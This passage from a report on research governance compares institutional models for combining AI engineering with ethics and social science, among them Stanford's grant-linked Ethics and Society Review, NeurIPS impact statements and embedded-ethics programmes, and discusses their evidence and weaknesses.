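The case still shows a weakness of this form, since one director and one main funder can create a social division quickly and close it just as quickly. While the division exists, its staff have stable access to a technical centre, but they share a budget with much larger groups whose success is easier to measure.

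### Paired programmes

Sweden protects the money for social research by keeping it in a separate programme. The Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP), hosted by Linköping University, began in 2015 with money mainly from the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation. It funds technical research, professorships and a large graduate school. A sister programme for the humanities and social sciences, WASP-HS, followed in 2019. Umeå University hosts it, and the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation is its main funder.

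The universities appoint and employ the researchers in both programmes. The foundations set each programme's budget, and the programmes distribute the money through calls for projects and posts. WASP, the technical programme, has a planned budget of more than 6 billion Swedish kronor, roughly nine times WASP-HS's maximum of 660 million. WASP's budget is larger partly because it runs longer and needs equipment.

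Compared with the Japanese case, separate funding has a clear benefit, because WASP's managers cannot close WASP-HS to pay for more engineers. A WASP-HS doctoral student in law or sociology also has supervisors, courses and fellow students from related fields, and does not have to justify interview studies to computer scientists as research.

WASP and WASP-HS hold joint events, but because they are separate programmes, an engineer can plan, fund and finish a WASP project without meeting anyone from WASP-HS. A sociologist can end up studying a system years after its designers made the decisions she would have questioned, and even excellent findings may then come too late to change it. The programmes could reduce this problem by reserving some money for projects with a leader from each, provided that both leaders have to approve the design.

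### An institute inside a philosophy faculty

Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI began work in 2021 with a gift from the financier Stephen A. Schwarzman. It is part of the Faculty of Philosophy, and its director, Edward Harcourt, is a philosopher. *About the Institute* describes research across philosophy, law, social science and computer science, "anchored in philosophy and humane learning". One of the institute's aims is to make ethics part of developing technology from the earliest possible stages.

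Ethicists in a philosophy department have colleagues who can judge their arguments about consent or moral status, and nobody expects them to help launch a product. Ethicists in a technical centre rarely have these conditions. Those in a philosophy department can also conclude that a type of system should not exist, which may be harder for an ethicist whose salary comes from an engineering grant.

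The engineers work elsewhere in the university or in companies, so the institute has to attract them through events, partnerships and fellowships. These are voluntary, so a team building a hospital program could skip them all, and the teams that most need advice may be the most likely to do so. The institute also writes some apps and open-source code of its own.

The institute compares its task with philosophers' contribution to medical ethics some 40 years ago. The comparison is fair as far as the ideas go, but medical ethics changed what doctors did partly because hospitals set up ethics committees and funders required review boards, which researchers could not ignore. A philosophy faculty has no such power over an engineering department.

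A faculty has power over the institutes inside it. The Oxford institute's description does not cover who appoints its staff or controls its spending, but a former institute in the same philosophy faculty provides an example. The Future of Humanity Institute studied large-scale risks, including those from AI, and employed mathematicians and computer scientists as well as philosophers. By the institute's own account, the faculty froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed in April 2024.

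That is one side's account, and a faculty may have good reasons to restrain a group that grows faster than the faculty can supervise. Still, an administration built around philosophy lecturers is poorly suited to an institute that wants to hire a software engineer at short notice and on an engineer's salary.

### A national centre over several universities

Denmark opened its National Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Society (CAISA) in May 2025. University Post's *New AI centre launches at University of Copenhagen* reports that the centre received 50.7 million Danish kroner for three years, from parliament's research reserve and the Ministry for Digital Affairs. Its partners are the universities of Copenhagen, Aarhus and Aalborg, the Technical University of Denmark and the IT University of Copenhagen. Its main office is in Copenhagen's social science faculty, and it has a second site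 at Aalborg. The director, Rebecca Adler-Nissen, is a political scientist, and her deputy, Thomas Moeslund, comes from Aalborg.

The government decides how much money the centre gets. The report on the launch does not explain how the partners divide it or who approves appointments, but in a consortium like this each university normally employs its own researchers. Researchers from different universities work together on joint projects, four of which began as pilots before the formal opening. Visiting fellowships bring in other researchers temporarily.

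Adler-Nissen's example of a useful project is a public chatbot that answers citizens equally well regardless of their age, gender, where they live or whether they have dyslexia. Engineers can measure whether the answers are correct, but somebody also has to find out how people with dyslexia phrase their questions and what they do when a reply confuses them. No single partner is likely to have the best people for both tasks. CAISA also advises the ministries and municipalities that would run such a chatbot, so its findings can directly reach the people who could use them.

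The grant is small for the roughly 20 staff Adler-Nissen expected within a few months. Even if the whole grant went to them, it would come to around 845,000 kroner per person per year to cover salaries, travel and projects. The grant period is also short. A Danish doctorate takes three years, so a student who started six months after the launch would still be writing when the first grant ran out. Postdoctoral researchers, whom the centre was recruiting at its launch, fit the timetable better, but they need to start looking for their next job almost as soon as they have learned to work together.

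National centres with many partners tend to fail because the partners are only weakly committed to them. Each university has reason to keep its strongest people on its own projects and treat the shared centre as an extra. Putting university leaders in charge can help. ENS-PSL's *AI and Society Institute* describes a comparable body in Paris whose seven-member steering committee includes the heads of three academic partners. These leaders can commit their institutions to a decision, but their other duties may leave them little time for the committee.

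### The career problem

All five forms depend on people who are willing to work outside their own discipline, but universities mostly judge people within one. The health economist from the start of this section could spend a year with an engineering team and persuade it to predict illness instead of cost. That might be the most valuable work of her career, but her CV would show it only as a middle authorship on a machine-learning paper.

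Departments judge candidates by different standards, so each might admire the record of a researcher who studies AI's social impact but prefer another candidate's. A committee of economists would look for articles in economics journals, which can take years to accept a paper. A computer science department would compare her with people who publish several papers a year at conferences such as NeurIPS, and would probably want evidence that she had invented a method. In history and some other humanities, a candidate for tenure normally needs a book.

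Research on scientists in general suggests that interdisciplinary work carries a career penalty, but also some benefit. In a 2017 study of almost 900 scientists at American research centres, Erin Leahey, Christine Beckman and Taryn Stanko found that those who did more interdisciplinary work published fewer papers but were cited more. In 2016, Lindell Bromham, Russell Dinnage and Xia Hua examined more than 18,000 applications to an Australian research funder and found that more interdisciplinary proposals were less likely to be funded. A young researcher who does interdisciplinary work may therefore have fewer papers and grants before the tenure decision, and gain the citations only after it. Neither study covered AI institutes specifically, where demand for mixed skills may reduce the penalty.

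The Japanese centre shows how a measure can unintentionally favour one group. Sugiyama's review tabulates the centre's papers at leading machine-learning conferences, and its count for NeurIPS rose from 21 in 2020 to 46 in 2025. Such a table leaves out Nakagawa's work on the government's principles. Sugiyama mentions that work on another page, but gives no comparable figure for it.

Fixed-term contracts make researchers' job prospects elsewhere more important. The centre hired 321 mainly young researchers and technical staff to full-time posts over ten years, and 224 had moved on by March 2026, many to universities and companies. The director presents this as a success in training people, and it may well be one. The figures do not list lawyers and social scientists separately from engineers, and engineers could more easily find jobs in industry if a university turned them down.

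Stanford's larger teams may help some members more than others. A professional research engineer does not need tenure and can show working software. A junior sociologist who joins the same team still has to satisfy a sociology department, and a paper with 25 authors will not help her much there. Unless the team leaves her time to write her own articles, she would be sensible to join later or not at all.

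Established professors can take the risk, which may be one reason why they lead these institutes. But they seldom have time to work with a project team every week, so the close work tends to fall to people whose careers it can damage. The cheapest remedy is for the institute and the department to agree in writing, before they hire someone, which kinds of work will count towards promotion and who will judge it. An institute with its own permanent posts can set the criteria itself, but these posts cost more, and the person hired could lose their job if the institute closes.

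### What evaluators have examined

Only the Japanese centre has a substantial public record of outside evaluation. MEXT (2020) evaluated the project that funded it, and committee members with an interest in the project stayed out of the deliberations. The national science council reviewed that evaluation two years later. In papers from Japan's Cabinet Office (2022), a reviewer noted that an assessment before the project had called for better employment conditions, but the mid-term evaluation covered recruitment and apparently left out those conditions. The reviewer added that the answers to questions suggested some work on conditions was under way.

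Sugiyama's ten-year review is the most detailed account, though he was reporting on his own centre. He counts papers, prizes, partner companies and departures, but not the technical projects that changed because someone in the society group objected. That is the figure that would justify having such a group in the same centre.

No independent evaluation of HAI's structure seems to be public, and the merger is too recent for anyone to have judged its results. Oxford's structure also seems to have no public independent evaluation. There seems to be no published test of whether Sweden's pairing has changed what WASP's engineers build, and CAISA was still on its first grant in late 2026. None of the five appears to have published a study of how its junior social scientists' careers turned out. The weaknesses in the table below are therefore inferred mostly from how the forms work and from single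 cases, not from measured comparisons.

| Form and case | Who appoints staff | Who controls the money | Where engineers and social scientists meet | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-school hub (Stanford HAI) | Mostly departments, some posts jointly | HAI awards grants; control of the overall budget is not public | Grants, research centres, planned teams of 20 to 30 | Members use the name and stay in their departments |
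| Divisions in one centre (RIKEN AIP) | The centre, often for fixed terms | The centre, from a ministry subsidy | Mainly between teams, by choice | One decision can close the social division |
| Paired programmes (WASP and WASP-HS) | Universities | Wallenberg foundations and the two programmes | Joint events | Social research runs alongside the engineering and arrives late |
| Institute in a humanities faculty (Oxford) | Not set out publicly; the faculty has influence | Not set out publicly; a donor's gift started it | Events, fellowships, some software projects | Engineers can ignore it |
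| National centre (CAISA) | Probably each partner university | Government sets the grant; the division among partners is not public | Joint projects, two sites, fellowships | Short funding and weak attachment |

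## Ethics review as a condition of research funding

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) gives engineers a reason to listen to social scientists, because the engineers' HAI grant depends on the review. Putting both groups on the same mailing list may not give engineers that reason.

Stanford's ethics and society review grew out of a rejected grant application. Debra Satz, a philosopher and dean at Stanford, wrote in an email that review boards look at risks to human subjects but not at risks to human society. The computer scientist Michael Bernstein turned her remark into a proposal, as the founders recount in Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*. Satz, Bernstein and the political scientist Margaret Levi took the proposal to the leaders of Stanford HAI, who introduced them to the medical ethicist David Magnus. HAI began a one-year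 pilot in spring 2020.

### From the statement to the money

The process has five steps.

1. The researchers add a statement of about one page to their grant proposal. It describes the main risks to society, to groups within it and to other countries, and explains what the team will do about them.
2. HAI reviews the proposals for merit and picks those it would like to fund. Only these go to the ESR panel.
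3. At least two panellists read each proposal, one from its broad field and one with a different perspective. Each rates their concern from 1 to 5 and writes comments. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying or difficult cases.
4. Every team receives the comments. Teams whose projects cause little concern need do nothing more. The others reply in writing, sometimes after a meeting, and the panellists consider whether the reply is good enough.
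5. The panel sends HAI a recommendation and HAI releases the money. If the panel and the researchers cannot agree, HAI's leaders decide.

The first panel drew members from nine departments, including anthropology and computer science. Panellists comment anonymously in the first round, and the chairs handle the discussion after that, to avoid conflict between colleagues. The panel's part of the review takes one to two weeks.

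Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, a guide for applicants, recommends describing three things for each risk: what could go wrong, what principle researchers in the field should follow, and what this team commits to build or do as a result. For example, an employer might use a new sensor to watch its staff. The principle could be that the people being sensed should control the data, and the team could commit to running the software on the user's own device and keeping the data there. The ESR began asking for commitments because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

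### How it differs from an IRB

The ESR covers what the federal rule tells an institutional review board to leave aside, and it works by different means.

| | IRB | ESR |
|---|---|---|
| Whose risks count | People who take part in the study | Society, groups within it and other countries |
| When the harm would occur | During the research | Mostly afterwards, in products or policy |
| What researchers cannot do without approval | Begin collecting data or pay participants | Receive the grant |
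| Source of its authority | Federal regulation | An agreement with the funder |
| If the plan changes | The team must amend its protocol, which also expires | The founders planned a check at the annual grant report |

Researchers often confused the funding ethics review with review by an institutional review board (IRB). In the first year, 14 of 35 statements for small grants discussed matters that belong to an IRB, such as participants' consent. Magnus recalls a team developing wearable robots that had thought carefully about the safety of its volunteers but not at all about the privacy of later users.

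The ESR has less authority than an IRB because a team that dislikes its advice can seek funding elsewhere. But no regulation prescribes the ESR's forms, so the organisers can rewrite them every year.

### A tool that could help design poisons

One team applied to HAI for money to build a program that predicts the toxicity of new compounds before chemists make them. Someone who wanted a poison could use such a program to search for molecules with high predicted toxicity. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug-discovery company reported that they had tried this with their own software. It generated 40,000 candidate molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX.

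Stanford HAI (2024) describes this case in a submission to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large US public funder of research. The Stanford team noticed the danger while writing its statement, helped by the examples in the ESR's instructions. The researchers promised to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel urged them to go further because the tool would be so attractive to malicious users. That advice seems right, since malicious users would ignore a notice about proper use.

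The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. Sadasivan Shankar and Richard Zare published an article on the problem in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. The team voluntarily went back to the ESR for more advice, which led the ESR to start work on a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

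The review changed what these researchers worked on. It is less clear whether it made poisons harder to design, because Stanford HAI does not report what safeguards the final tool had or whether the team released it.

### Promises that were too vague

One of the larger proposals came from six professors in computer science, education and psychology who wanted to build AI tutors. Bernstein and colleagues report that the panel raised a concern that the tutor, if it learned to maximise long-term engagement, could do well by focusing on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglecting those likely to drop out, who are more often poor. The hospital program had a similar fault because it used spending as a measure of illness, but here the panel identified the problem before anyone had built the system. The team replied that solving it was one of the project's aims, and agreed to work with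 experts on educational equity throughout.

The panel also questioned a promise that the tutors would "force-multiply" teachers. It asked what specifically would make the system more useful as an aid to teachers than as a substitute for them. The researchers cited evidence that teachers are among the workers least likely to lose their jobs to AI, and agreed to design for a classroom with a teacher in it. That commitment constrains the software's design, but it does not prevent a school from using the tutors to have one teacher look after twice as many children.

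The NSF submission states that "augmenting, not replacing" is not a sufficient safeguard by itself, and gives the example of a tool that helps doctors make decisions. Doctors may come to accept the tool's suggestions uncritically, which psychologists call automation bias, and a team might cite the principle as a safeguard against this. ESR panellists might then ask how the principle affects the tool's design and use, and point out that patients with complex illnesses need more of a doctor's attention. The principle fails here because a doctor who approves every suggestion has not been replaced, yet her patients have lost the benefit of her judgement. A better answer might be to have her record her own diagnosis before she sees the tool's, and to test whether she still catches its mistakes.

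The panel sometimes accepted weaker commitments. A team from medicine and electrical engineering proposed a noninvasive way to sense stress at work. In its statement, the team acknowledged that oppressive employers and governments might abuse the technology, but offered only to take privacy seriously. When the panel sent the statement back, the team explained how it would protect its data, which did not address what a company might later do with the invention. The team then committed to explaining the design's privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. The panel considered this appropriate to the level of risk. These explanations may influence other engineers, but employers who want to monitor their staff are unlikely to read them.

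### What the first-year evaluation can support

In its first year, the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, 6 for large grants and 35 for small seed grants. It asked all 6 large projects and 10 of the seed projects (29%) to respond to its concerns, and 3 of the 10 had to do so more than once. It eventually supported all 41 proposals.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the seed projects' lead researchers and received answers from 23 of the 35 projects. Their charts total 26 respondents, so some projects apparently had more than one. All 26 were willing to submit future proposals to the ESR, and 15 of them (58%) agreed that it had influenced the design of their project.

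These figures come from only 26 respondents, so they are imprecise. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the programme's official page, gives a 95% confidence interval for each, which is roughly the range of true values that fit the sample. The interval is 87% to 100% for willingness to return and 37% to 77% for influence on design. The 87% limit is what one would expect from a unanimous sample of this size: if 86.8% of all such researchers were willing, 26 chosen at random would all be willing only 2.5% of the time (0.868²⁶ ≈ 0.025), the usual cut-off.

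Among researchers whom the panel had asked to respond, four of six (67%) reported an influence, but with so few people the same method gives an interval of about 22% to 96%.

The intervals also don't account for the 12 projects from which nobody replied. If one person from each had replied, the share reporting an influence could have ranged from 39%, if all had said no, to 71%, if all had said yes.

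Respondents were also less enthusiastic than the headline figures suggest. Of the 15 who reported an influence, five agreed only "somewhat", so only 10 of 26 (38%) agreed more firmly. About eight of the 26 would return only if a funder required it. That is still a good result for a compulsory procedure, but respondents seem to have tolerated the review more than they wanted it.

Interviews with 16 grantees, conducted by researchers from outside the ESR's faculty, are more informative. Four grantees named a concrete change they had made, and two of these changes were large. One engineer studying well-being in buildings said the team might turn the whole project into research on privacy. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work later. Five saw no effect, and one had already collected the data that worried the panel. Concrete changes by a quarter of the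 grantees are a respectable result, given that the review required one page of writing and a short wait.

Even this figure depends on the researchers' own accounts. The evaluation had no control group of similar projects that skipped the review, and no earlier measurement of the researchers' habits. A few had applied to HAI partly because of the review, so they were probably more receptive than most. The interviews ended in February 2021, within a year of the pilot's start and long before anyone could tell whether the projects would do harm. The evaluation therefore gives evidence that some researchers think and plan differently after the ESR, but not that the ESR reduces harm.

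The panel identified new risks far more often than it suggested ways to address them. It raised risks that the researchers had not mentioned in 26 of the 35 seed projects, which is strong evidence that researchers working alone miss risks. It suggested specific remedies for only six projects and a possible collaborator for two. One medical researcher complained that the panel had not helped with the hard part, which was judging how much a particular concern mattered. Researchers from several fields wanted more examples and more specific questions.

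The review had part of its effect before the panel had read anything. An engineer said the team spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because it did not want to embarrass itself in front of the reviewers.

### The risks that come up most

By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals and worked with more than 250 researchers. Stanford HAI puts the research money involved at over $67 million. This exceeds the $60 million HAI had awarded in grants by 2026, so the figure may include money researchers requested but did not receive, or funds from partners.

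Staff code each proposal and the panel's comments by the risks they mention. Bias came up in 80% of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. Loss of privacy came up in 45%, errors by the tool in 34%, leaving affected communities out of the design in 26%, and mistakes by users in 23%.

These figures count concerns, and a project that mentions bias may turn out to have none. They also depend on the application instructions and the makeup of the panel. The instructions list unrepresentative data and misuse among the common risks, so applicants are likely to write about them, and a panel with more economists might have found more threats to wages. The figures still help a new review board see which expertise it will need most often.

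### Conference impact statements

Machine-learning conferences ask similar questions, but only when the research is finished. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers in *AI Ethics Statements*. The statements averaged 169 words and used more positive words than negative ones. About 10% of papers in effect opted out, including a quarter of theory papers, which the organisers had said could do so. A few statements were much longer than average, including 4,337 words in OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 language model.

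*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) is a close reading of 300 of the statements. Efficiency was the most common of the impacts counted, appearing in 30% of statements, and authors often presented it as good in itself. Bias appeared in 24%, privacy in 19% and effects on work in 6%. Some authors named only benefits, and one team declared that its work had no negative effects on society.

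Authors had little incentive to write better statements. The organisers had promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, although they reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. In a survey of 50 researchers cited by Nanayakkara and colleagues, respondents tended to see the statement as a burden, though most had spent less than two hours on it. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) adds that nobody had explained exactly what the statements were for, and that it made sense for authors short of time to work on the paper instead.

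NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist in 2021. The checklist still includes a question on whether a paper discusses both positive and negative effects. Authors can answer it by pointing to an appendix, as *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) does.

Reviewers can also flag a paper for a separate ethics review, which gives them more influence. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) examines how long this influence lasts. The study uses ICLR, another leading conference, because it publishes rejected papers along with their reviews. It found 446 cases in which a flagged paper was rejected by ICLR or withdrawn, and a new version was later published.

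In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing related to the flag, and in 153 they had mainly changed the wording. They had changed their methods or procedures in only 76 cases (17%), for instance by removing identifying details or adding a safety test. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection.

The true effect of a flag could be larger, because the study misses authors who abandoned a project. It could also be smaller, since some of the 76 teams may have made the change for other reasons. The study covers only rejected or withdrawn papers, whose authors no longer needed to please those reviewers.

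This 17% can't be compared directly with the ESR's 58%, because Nishi and colleagues compared documents, whereas the Stanford survey asked people for their impressions. Comparing documents would also work well for the ESR, since Stanford holds the teams' written commitments and most of the resulting papers should be public. A few research assistants could check how many commitments the teams kept.

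For now, the best argument for review at the funding stage is practical. A team can change its label in an afternoon before it collects data, but would have to repeat its experiments if the paper were already finished. Nishi and colleagues recommend an ethics submission before the full paper, and they want authors to disclose earlier ethics flags when they submit to another conference.

### Objections

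Bernstein was surprised that so few researchers complained about red tape. One page and a week or two is not much to ask for a grant. But nearly all the interviewees said they would not have time for a heavier process, and one engineer felt the last round of questions was "busy work" that could not affect the design.

The burden on reviewers is more serious. In the first year, about 15 panellists reviewed 41 proposals with at least two readers each, an average of at least five or six readings per person. At the same rate, 400 proposals would need almost 150 panellists. Bernstein and colleagues think that staff or junior researchers could screen out about half the proposals, but the rest would still need more than 70 panellists. Few universities could find that many willing professors with suitable knowledge. Magnus calls scale the biggest challenge.

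Reviewers also need to understand the work. In interviews for *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), security researchers said that most review boards lacked the expertise to advise on more technical studies, and that boards rarely made them think deeply about ethics. The ESR pairs a reader from the field with one from outside it, which is a sensible response if both are available.

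Box-ticking is harder to prevent. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) argues that approval before a study has become a hurdle for some researchers, who stop thinking about ethics once they clear it. The ESR's founders avoided a form with boxes for this reason and describe the panel as a coach, but their applicants asked for more templates and examples. More structure makes it easier to copy last year's answer, but it can also improve applicants' thinking. An example helped the toxicity team find its most important risk. It seems reasonable to give applicants a list of risks and still require them to write the commitments themselves.

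Once HAI has paid the grant, the ESR panel loses most of its influence, just as conference reviewers do after a rejection. A team could then quietly drop a safeguard that turned out to be expensive. The second review that Dawson and colleagues propose, held after the research, would address this weakness. HAI could hold back a tenth of each grant until the team had accounted for its commitments.

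Some critics worry that ethics review could restrict academic freedom. *Charting Ethical Tensions in Multispecies Technology Research through Beneficiary-Epistemology Space* (2024) summarises complaints from social scientists that universities use ethics boards to avoid embarrassment and weed out politically sensitive studies. Bernstein and colleagues reply that researchers whom the ESR turns down can seek money elsewhere. This is a good answer unless every funder adopts a similar review. The survey also gives the critics some support, since 73% of respondents thought the review had made public criticism of their project less likely. Researchers may have good reasons to value that, but a panel that came to see its job as protecting Stanford's reputation would start to avoid controversial work as well as harmful work.

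So far the panel has hardly used its power to reject proposals. At least one panellist wanted to veto several projects in the first year, but the panel supported them all. Of the 26 survey respondents, 20 agreed that it should be able to reject a proposal. Engineers were more hesitant in the interviews. One feared that HAI would end up funding projects by a weighted score of scientific merit and social good, and another argued that worrying technologies need more research, not less. According to the NSF submission, when no feasible safeguard is sufficient, the ESR explains its view to the team and informs the funder. The submission does not report how often this has happened. Publishing a few refusals, with reasons, would help outsiders judge whether the panel is too strict or too lenient.

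An essay on anticipatory ethics from the Knight First Amendment Institute acknowledges that people are bad at predicting a technology's social effects, but argues that designers have to try because some harms would arrive before anyone could devise a remedy. Much of what the ESR asks for is also less ambitious than prediction. Seeing that a tutor rewarded for retention might neglect the students most likely to leave, for example, did not require a forecast of the future of education.

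### The process in 2026 and its imitators

The ESR is still running. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* call offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each, with proposals due on 18 August and decisions in November. Applicants had to devote the third page of their proposals to an ESR statement. The call lists the ESR's recommendation among its selection criteria, alongside novelty and intellectual merit. If HAI weighs the recommendation against the other criteria, applicants are now competing partly on ethics, which is what the engineer feared. The listing may equally be a reminder that the panel can still object. Grantees must file a final report on their findings, impact and publications, but the call does not ask them to report on the commitments in their ESR statements.

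Requirements vary even within HAI. A 2026 grant call it ran with the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford, asked for an ethics statement of only one to three paragraphs (Stanford HAI and Hoover Institution's *Call for HAI-Hoover TPA Seed Grants on AI and Geopolitics*).

Other organisations have drawn on the process, but there seems to be no public example of another university that withholds grant money in the same way. Stanford University (2023) reported that other Stanford programmes were exploring it and that several large, unnamed technology companies were using it as a model. The Stanford Daily reported that researchers had also asked the ESR to look at projects outside the formal grant process. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity, has paid for the ESR's expansion, according to CASBS, the Stanford research centre that helps run it. *Conference Submission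 and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) names Northeastern, Pittsburgh and Utah as universities with pools of experts whom researchers can consult voluntarily, which is cheaper than required review.

Where national law lets universities decide what their ethics committees review, they can broaden the committees' scope instead of creating a new body. *Pushing the Limits* (2026) proposes this for computing research with a large environmental impact, which often needs no ethics review because it involves no human participants.

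The European Union linked ethics review to funding before Stanford did, and on a far larger scale. Under its Horizon 2020 programme, every proposal in line for funding went through an ethics procedure. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes this procedure for two of the programme's grant schemes. Applicants completed a checklist, at least two outside experts screened the proposals that needed it, and serious cases went on to a fuller assessment. This shows that a funder can run ethics review for thousands of proposals if it sorts them first. However, much depended on applicants recognising their own problems, since they had to write an ethics annex only if they had declared an issue. Horizon Europe, which followed in 2021, added questions about AI's possible effects on matters such as jobs, democracy and surveillance.

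The United States may move in the same direction. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 requires the NSF to include ethical, social, safety and security considerations in its merit review, as Social Science Space reports, and the agency asked for advice on how to do it. Applicants to the NSF already describe how their work could benefit society. Stanford HAI recommended that they also describe how it could do harm, and that the NSF add one or two suitable reviewers to its existing panels, because a separate board would take more time. This proposal would reach far more researchers than HAI can, but it would leave out the rounds of feedback, which three of the researchers who went through them at Stanford considered the most helpful part.

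## Ethicists and social scientists working inside technical projects

Stanford's ESR panel reads a proposal before the work starts, so it cannot ask about decisions the team does not yet know it will face. A philosopher, lawyer or social scientist who joins the team can ask about those decisions as they come up. She can object while the engineers are still choosing their data, and she hears about changes of plan that a reviewer would never see. But she usually has no authority over the project, and nearly all the evidence that people in her position make a difference comes from them and their hosts.

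### Mapping a decision with a visitor

Erik Fisher, a social scientist at Arizona State University, developed Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR) while a member of a nanoscale engineering laboratory. Its procedure is unusually definite. A visitor, typically a doctoral student in the humanities or social sciences, spends 12 weeks in a laboratory and regularly goes through current decisions with the researchers. For each decision, they write down the opportunity, considerations, alternatives and possible outcomes.

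Suppose such a visitor had joined the team that built the hospital program. The answers in this table are invented.

| Part of the decision | The visitor's question | First meeting | Three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | What do you have to decide now? | Nothing much, since the team is about to train the model | Which quantity the model should predict |
| Considerations | What matters to the choice? | Spending records are complete, and other developers use them | Whether equally ill patients cost the same |
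| Alternatives | What else could you do? | Predict spending over two years instead of one | Predict the number of active chronic conditions |
| Outcomes | What might follow from each option? | An accurate forecast of costs | Different patients reach the top of the list, so the team trains both models and compares them |

Obermeyer and colleagues found that training a model to predict chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The developers could have made the same comparison in the time it takes to train a second model.

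*Sociotechnical integration research* describes the intended change in three stages. At first, social and economic factors shape the work unnoticed. The researchers then come to recognise these factors, and finally they take them into account in their decisions. The visitor only asks questions, which makes the method easy to accept but also limits it. A visitor who did not know that hospitals spend less on Black patients might ask a good question about the label, be told that cost is a reasonable measure of need, and move on.

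Fisher and Guston reported in *STIR* (2011) that the main STIR project placed ten doctoral students in about 20 laboratories in ten countries. Fisher later counted more than 30 laboratories. Most of the laboratories worked on biology, nanotechnology or other physical sciences, not AI. The students often met the attitude shown in the first column of answers in the table. One laboratory director told a visitor, "We don't really make decisions around here." Later, a participant in the visitor's study stopped mid-conversation and said, "I guess this really is a decision!"

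Some laboratories also changed their practices. After a visitor asked about safety at a group presentation, several researchers went back to wearing lab coats. A researcher studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates had found nothing in the wet part of the cycle. He switched to the dry part after the option came up in a session with the visitor, and got revealing results. A genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients. Another researcher stopped throwing nanomaterials into the municipal waste and called a meeting about whether they were hazardous. The group couldn't settle the question, and he complained that the discussion might have been a "waste of time" because it had slowed his research.

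These changes are real, but they are mostly small and took place inside the laboratory, where the researchers had control. They are little evidence of whether a visitor can prevent harm from a product that someone else uses years later. The evidence is also weak because the visitors recorded the changes themselves and the project reported them to its own funder. Each student visited two similar laboratories, usually in different countries, but both had a visitor, so comparing them cannot show what would have happened without one.

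Evidence on how long the changes lasted is limited. A year and a half after one visit, the laboratory's director said that some new practices had lasted and others hadn't. He thought the ones that lasted were connected to a graduate student's own research motivations. If he was right, a visitor should look for arguments that matter to the engineers' work as well as to society. This would have been easy in the hospital program, because a model that misjudges illness is worse at finding ill patients.

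The visitor also has to understand the work. One STIR student took a graduate physics course before she could follow her hosts' discussions properly. Another learned to run genetic experiments well enough to help a scientist at her next laboratory. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from more than 70 ethics workshops with engineering teams at Google between 2019 and 2025. It describes 23 ways such workshops fail. For instance, engineers may find the material irrelevant to their project or doubt that the facilitator understands the technology, and junior staff may keep quiet in front of senior staff.

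This paper is one of the largest recent collections of experience working with AI engineers, and its list of failures is probably useful to anyone planning a workshop. But the teams volunteered, and six of the seven authors work or have worked at Google. The paper includes no formal measure of outcomes and describes its list as a set of hypotheses. It gives plausible reasons why engineers lose interest but does not estimate how often a workshop changes a product.

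### Embedded ethics in Munich

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) wanted an ethicist or social scientist to belong to the project throughout development, rather than visit for 12 weeks, an approach called *embedded ethics*. In *Embedded ethics*, McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022) proposed it for medical AI because published principles gave developers little practical help. The university had begun trying the approach in 2019, and *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2024) reports on seven projects.

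Ideally, the embedded researcher starts while the team is writing its proposal. She agrees on her role with the team and works out whom the technology will affect. During development she attends the regular meetings, watches how people make decisions, interviews colleagues and possible users, and checks the data for bias. She reports back quickly enough for the team to act on her findings. At the end she helps write up the system's limitations. Because she is doing research of her own, she can learn things from doctors or patients that neither she nor the engineers knew.

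What changed in the technical work varied a good deal between projects:

- A program to advise hospitals on moral dilemmas took in estimates of patients' quality of life after treatment, as well as how much longer they might live.
- A project on skin disease and medical imaging held workshops on what its models were for and where they might fail. The team then published one model with a *model card*, a short description of its intended uses and limits.
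- A project on chest X-rays found that its models' performance differed more between men and women among old patients than among young ones, which put old women at a particular disadvantage.
- A neurotechnology project identified the need for exit plans for people with brain implants, who may need maintenance after a clinical trial has ended.

Only the first of these clearly changed what a program took into account when making a recommendation. A model card gives later users a warning but doesn't improve the model, and the X-ray analysis found a fault that somebody still had to fix. It may matter that the hospital-dilemma team had four members, one of them an ethicist who acted as a co-designer and helped choose the moral framework and variables. As with STIR, the account comes from the people who did the embedding, and nobody compared the seven projects with similar ones that had no ethicist.

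The best-documented Munich case is GARMI, a humanoid robot for helping older people. *Putting Embedded Ethics and Social Science into practice* (Breuer, Witz and colleagues, 2024) describes more than four years of work by ethicists, lawyers, social scientists and robotics engineers. The embedded researchers joined two years after the robotics initiative began, too late for its first decisions but while the engineers were still building their first prototype.

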